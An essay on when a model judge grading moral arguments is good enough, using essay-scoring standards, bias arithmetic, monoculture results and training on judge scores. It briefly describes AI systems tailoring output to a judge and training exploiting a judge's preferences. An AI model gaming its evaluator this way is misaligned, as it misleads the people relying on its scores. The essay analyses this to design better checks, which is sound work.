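A model judge matches the human baseline if it agrees with philosophers as much as they agree with each other. Matching that baseline is good enough only if the model's mistakes do no more damage than a philosopher's.

### The case for parity

The argument for treating a model judge like any other expert is that, without an answer key, we have no better standard than expert agreement. If the judge does as well as the experts, rejecting it leaves the grading to people who are no more reliable. Rejecting it may also leave most of the grading undone, because experts grade slowly.

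Essay marking is the closest precedent. Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, wrote guidelines for programs that score high-stakes tests alongside human raters. All three worked at Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organisation. Liu, Brew and colleagues (2014), in *Automated Scoring of Constructed-Response Science Items*, list the main limits:

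- The program's weighted kappa with human scores should be at least 0.70.
- The program's agreement with humans should be no more than 0.10 below the agreement between two humans.
- The program's average score should be within 0.15 standard deviations of the humans' average.

The second limit is close to parity, since it lets a program be only slightly worse than a person. The first is a fixed minimum, which testers also apply to correlations. In *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023) trace this minimum to the idea that the program should account for about half the variation in scores (0.7 squared is 0.49). Liu and colleagues call the choice of a kappa threshold "rather arbitrary" and used looser standards for their own low-stakes science questions.

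These limits make sense when human raters agree well, but not when they disagree a lot. The table uses correlations and assumes that everyone's errors are independent.

| Agreement between two humans | Perfect judge's agreement with one human | Lowest agreement the 0.10 rule permits | Correlation with quality of a judge at that level | A human's correlation with quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
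| 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.58 |

If graders agree only as much as journal reviewers do (0.34), even a perfect judge fails the 0.70 minimum. The 0.10 rule on its own is too lenient, because it would pass a judge much less accurate than a typical human.

According to ETS's *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021), Williamson and colleagues suggested 0.70 for agreement between human raters too, which avoids both problems. Their guidelines therefore support accepting a judge that does as well as human raters only if those raters already agree well with each other.

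### What replaced the fixed thresholds

ETS now says that no single threshold suits every test. It prefers a measure that compares the program with the "true score" (the average of unlimited human raters):

PRMSE = 1 − (average squared gap between the program's score and the true score) / (variance of the true scores)

PRMSE stands for proportional reduction in mean squared error. A program that gave every essay the average score would get 0, and one that always gave the true score would get 1. Unlike kappa, PRMSE doesn't fall just because individual human scores are noisy.

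ETS suggests a minimum of 0.70, and about 0.95 for a program that directly replaces human raters while the rest of the test stays the same. Between those values, the threshold should rise with the stakes and with how much the program's score counts. In one example, ETS suggests 0.75 for a fairly transparent program on a high-stakes writing test, where the final score averages the program's mark with a human's. In another, it suggests 0.80, on a closely related measure, for a much less transparent program that scores low-stakes questions on its own.

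ETS defends the 0.70 minimum partly on the grounds that it holds programs to the "same standard" as people, since testers often require a reliability of 0.70 from human raters. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) compares programs with people more directly, saying that an AI grader's PRMSE should be comparable to a second human rater's.

In ethics, a model judge with a PRMSE of 0.70 would be more accurate than a typical philosopher, so requiring 0.70 would be a higher standard than parity. If a judge's scores have the right average and spread, its PRMSE is the square of its correlation with the true score. For a human grader, that squared correlation equals single-rater reliability, which might be 0.4 to 0.6 for philosophers with a good rubric. ETS also warns that a human reliability of around 0.30 or less casts doubt on whether raters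 can use the rubric properly. In that case, fixing the rubric would be better than debating how closely a model should match the raters.

A model judge's score for a moral argument also usually counts for more than one score in an exam, because a judge that grades alone determines 100% of the points. Casabianca and colleagues added noise to a program's scores for one writing task, which was worth 8.7% of the points in the shortest version of a test. When the noise cut the PRMSE from 0.99 to 0.46, the share of students placed in a different performance level than under human scoring rose from about 1% to about 10%.

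Programs can score essays more accurately than individual human raters, even when those raters disagree. On essays by English learners, Uto found an average weighted kappa of 0.50 between two raters, which is about what philosophers might reach. A program as accurate as one rater would reach about 0.58 against the average of two raters' scores. The best program in the comparison reached about 0.69, though its test set-up was slightly different. But that program was trained on thousands of human-scored essays, while Cooper and colleagues' dataset of philosophical critiques has only 951.

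The best objection to holding model judges and human reviewers to the same standard is that agreement measures the average size of a judge's errors, but not whether they lean in one direction. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026) reports that programs beat human raters on every metric when scoring French essays. The programs showed no bias by language, gender or task on a set of essays whose raters agreed strongly, but they did show biases on essays whose raters agreed weakly. Many moral arguments are probably more like the second group.

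Joanna Williamson's *Principles of AI use in marking* (2026), a working paper from England's exam regulator, Ofqual, explains that agreement alone shows only that a program can predict human marks. The program might do so using features unrelated to the quality of the work.

### One judge making every decision

People who want a higher standard for models point out that a model's errors can all be biased in the same direction. According to ETS, testers typically expect a human rater's errors to be unrelated to anything else about the response, but a program's errors may not be. *Beyond correlation* (2024) similarly describes human errors as more random and machine errors as tending to be systematic.

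Suppose two equally good AI systems each write 400 moral explanations, and each explanation gets one score. If every score has a random error of 1 point, the difference between the two systems' averages has a standard error of √(1/400 + 1/400), or 0.07 points. Now suppose a model judge scores one system's explanations 0.3 points too high because of their style. Averaging 400 scores doesn't reduce this error, so the difference is still off by 0.3 points.

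If 20 people share the work equally instead, each grades 20 explanations from each system. Each person also favours one system by about 0.3 points, but independently of the others, so their preferences partly cancel out. The average preference is typically only 0.3/√20, or about 0.07 points.

| Source of error in the difference | 400 explanations per system | 4,000 explanations per system |
|---|---|---|
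| Random error of 1 point per score | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| One judge's liking of 0.3 points | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 20 humans' independent likings | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 20 humans' likings that correlate at 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

With 400 explanations from each system, the model judge would find a statistically significant difference between these equally good systems about 99% of the time. The human graders would do so about 16% of the time if the significance test didn't account for their preferences, which is still more than the intended 5%. Collecting more explanations would only make the judge's wrong answer look more certain.

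The last row matters because philosophers with similar training may share some of their likings, as several models may too.

### Editors, second chances and gaming

An editor can overrule a human reviewer's mistake, and an author can try another journal. If every journal used the same model judge, resubmitting would not provide a second opinion.

Suppose a good paper has a 50% chance of acceptance at each journal. If three journals decide independently, the chance that at least one accepts it is 87.5%. If all three use the same judge and it always gives the same verdict, the chance stays at 50%. Independent decisions also help weak papers. A weak paper with a 20% chance at each journal has a 49% chance across three independent journals, but only 20% if they share a judge. Sharing a judge therefore keeps out more weak papers, but makes the judge's mistakes much harder to escape by submitting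 elsewhere.

Writers can also learn what a widely used judge scores highly. Joanna Williamson quotes a warning from the 2012 ETS guidelines that students who know a program will mark their work are "very likely to adapt their test-taking behavior". A judge that agreed well with experts on ordinary arguments could do much worse once people, or AI systems, started tailoring their arguments to it.

The best objection to a higher standard is that demanding more agreement with experts wouldn't solve these problems. Suppose the true quality of the explanations has a standard deviation of 1 point, and a judge's only error is to add 0.3 points to explanations from one of the two systems. Its PRMSE would be 0.955, just above ETS's strictest threshold, yet it would still rank that system too high. In a judge that is otherwise only as accurate as a human grader, the same bias would lower its correlation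 with a human from 0.500 to 0.497, a drop too small for any realistic study of agreement to detect.

A model's biases are also easier to find than a person's. A researcher can have a model score thousands of pairs of texts that differ only in style, a task no philosopher would agree to do. Rejecting a model tested this way and relying on experts whose biases nobody has measured could make grading worse.

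### When everyone uses the same ranking

It can be harmful for many decision-makers to rely on one model, even if that model is unbiased. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove this for two firms that take turns, in random order, hiring one person each from the same pool. Each firm can use either its own evaluator's ranking or a more accurate ranking from a shared algorithm.

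Here is an example with invented numbers. The algorithm's first choice is worth 8 points to a firm on average and its second choice is worth 6, so two firms that both use it get 14 points in total. Each firm's own evaluator is less accurate, and its first choice is worth only 7.5 points. But the two evaluators often have different favourites, so the firm that chooses second can often still hire its evaluator's first choice. If that firm gets 6.7 points on average, the two firms get 14.2 in total, more than with the more accurate algorithm.

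Neither firm would want to give up the algorithm alone, though. A firm that switched to its own evaluator might get 7.5 points when choosing first and 6.4 when choosing second, because a rival still using the algorithm would take better candidates when it went first. The average would be 6.95, compared with 7 for staying with the algorithm. Both firms can therefore make sensible choices and end up worse off.

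Kleinberg and Raghavan show that this can happen however accurate the human evaluators are, if two conditions hold. When two independent rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second choice. The firm that chooses second must also do better when its rival's ranking is less accurate. The result doesn't apply to every algorithm that is more accurate than the human evaluators, since an almost perfect one would leave both firms better off.

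The theorem applies to grading only when people choose from a shared pool. If a researcher scores every argument on a fixed list, nobody removes an argument that someone else wanted, so the effect disappears. The effect could matter if several AI developers picked the best moral arguments from the same collection, or if one editor picked two arguments for a textbook. Kleinberg and Raghavan suggest that a hiring committee could choose one person, then meet the next day and make a fresh ranking before choosing another. The editor could similarly use a different judge for the second pick.

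*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) shows that, in a more general version of the model, firms that each choose their own source of advice get at least half the total value that the best combination of sources would give them. This limit on the damage is somewhat reassuring, though losing half the value would still be bad.

More importantly, the guarantee requires that, for any two candidates, the advice is more likely to rank them correctly than incorrectly. If there is no limit on how badly the advice can violate this condition, the losses can also be unlimited. A judge that consistently preferred a confident bad argument to a hedged good one would violate it. The guarantee is therefore weakest for the kind of shared error that people worry about most in model judges.

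### A different standard

We could require a model to agree with experts only as closely as they agree with each other, and test separately for errors that averaging won't remove. ETS already does this for groups of test takers. It compares the scoring program's average for each group with the human average, and commonly allows a gap of only 0.10 or 0.15 standard deviations. Treating each AI system as a group would catch the 0.3-point preference, which is about 0.21 standard deviations of the human scores in that example.

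For moral arguments, the tests would cover at least three things:

- **Rewording.** A judge should give nearly the same score to an argument and a faithful paraphrase of it.
- **Style and length.** Confident phrasing or padding shouldn't raise a score. A longer argument may deserve a higher score if it answers another objection, so the comparison has to keep the reasoning the same.
- **Moral theories.** Equally good arguments from a Kantian and a consequentialist should get equal scores on average.

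The first two tests are easy to run because they don't need human scores, although someone should check that the rewrites preserve the reasoning. If the two scores in a pair typically differ by 1 point, 400 pairs are enough to measure the average effect of a change in style to within about 0.1 points.

Bias towards one school of moral thought is harder to test for. A judge can fairly give Kantian arguments lower scores if those in the sample are worse, so researchers first need arguments of equal quality. ETS describes a similar approach to fairness, which compares different groups' scores on responses with equal human true scores. But if most of the human graders are consequentialists, their average may already favour consequentialist arguments. Giving each school equal weight would help, though someone still has to decide which schools to include.

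A model judge should also be stable over time, since its developer can update or withdraw it. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2025) propose best practices for gathering evidence about generative AI scoring. According to Joanna Williamson, their recommendations include studies of whether the model's scores stay consistent over time.

This standard also handles legitimate disagreement better than a demand for very high agreement. Suppose 70% of competent philosophers would pass an argument and 30% would fail it, all for defensible reasons. Two philosophers picked at random would agree 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A judge that passed 70% of arguments like this one would also agree with a random philosopher 58% of the time.

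A judge could reach at most 70% agreement, by always siding with the majority, so requiring 80% would rule out every judge. If we required 65%, we would accept the judge that ignores the minority but reject one that reflects how philosophers divide.

It would be more informative for the judge to report that about 30% of philosophers would probably fail the argument, though someone who needs a single verdict may reasonably prefer the majority's. Ordinary agreement coefficients give no credit for such a report because, as *Beyond correlation* points out, they treat variation between people as bad, which implies that there is one correct answer.

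The most obvious objection to this standard is that a judge could pass all three tests by giving every argument the same score, which is why it must also match experts' agreement. A harder objection to answer is that researchers can only test for biases they have thought of, and they may disagree about what counts as style. For example, a hedge such as "most people share this intuition" could be padding or an honest limit on the claim.

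It seems reasonable to test a model judge more carefully than a human reviewer, even though rejecting it for a weakness that many philosophers have may look unfair. A model's bias toward elegant prose could affect the grade of every argument, while one philosopher's affects only the arguments that philosopher grades.

### Ranking AI systems

To compare AI systems, a model judge only needs to match human reviewers' level of agreement, because averaging hundreds of scores removes most of the random error. The judge's bias between the systems needs a much stricter limit, well below the difference the researcher wants to detect. A judge with a 0.3-point bias can't settle which of two systems is better if they are 0.2 points apart.

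Checking for this bias directly takes a lot of human grading. If the 20 human graders scored all 800 explanations from the earlier example, the estimate of the judge's bias would have a margin of error of about 0.24 points. That is barely enough to detect a bias of 0.3, and the humans would already have ranked the systems themselves. A judge therefore saves work only if researchers can check it once and rely on the result for many later comparisons, or if they can use tests that need less human grading. For example, they could rewrite both systems' explanations in the same style and see whether the gap between the systems changes.

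### Training an AI system

A judge needs to meet a higher standard when a developer trains an AI system on its scores, because the training rewards whatever the judge scores highly. Even just picking the highest-scoring argument shows the problem. Suppose a system writes 100 arguments whose quality has a standard deviation of 1 point, and the judge's errors also have a standard deviation of 1 point. If both follow a bell curve, the top argument will score about 3.5 points above average but will be only about 1.8 points better than average.

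Choosing this way still improved the argument, so an imperfect judge can be useful for training. But its scores greatly exaggerate the improvement. Having the same judge score the winner again will reveal the exaggeration if the errors are random, but not if they come from a stable preference for certain phrases, because the second score will be just as inflated.

High agreement with experts before training is therefore weak evidence that a judge is safe to train on. Developers should have people grade some of the arguments the system writes during training, and repeat the tests for style, length and moral theory on them. A second judge not used in training could give an earlier warning, provided it doesn't share the first judge's preferences. If the first judge's scores keep rising while the human grades stay flat, developers should stop using that judge.

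### Judging one high-stakes answer

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether an AI system's argument for withdrawing treatment is sound. There is only one argument, so random error won't average out as it does in a ranking. A grader with a reliability of 0.5 will put an argument on the wrong side of average about 25% of the time, compared with about 10% for a grader with a reliability of 0.9.

A single philosopher would be too unreliable for this decision, and so would a model judge that only matched one. The higher standard should apply to the whole process, whoever does the grading. Averaging the scores of nine independent graders would raise the reliability from 0.5 to 0.9, but averaging nine runs of the same model would do so only if nearly all its errors changed from one run to the next.

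The exam regulator Ofqual (2026) says that using AI as the only means of determining a student's mark breaks its rules. Joanna Williamson sees more promise in having a model and a person mark separately and flagging large differences for review. The person doesn't see the model's mark first, so it can't influence theirs. The Texas Education Agency's *2024 STAAR Hybrid Scoring Study* covers another approach, in which a response goes to a human scorer when the program's confidence in its score is low. This doesn't catch wrong scores that the program gives with high confidence.

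For a single argument, the hospital can also ask the model for its objections instead of relying on the score, and have several people with different moral views check each one. A model that finds a serious flaw the experts missed is useful even if nobody would trust it to decide how many points to deduct.
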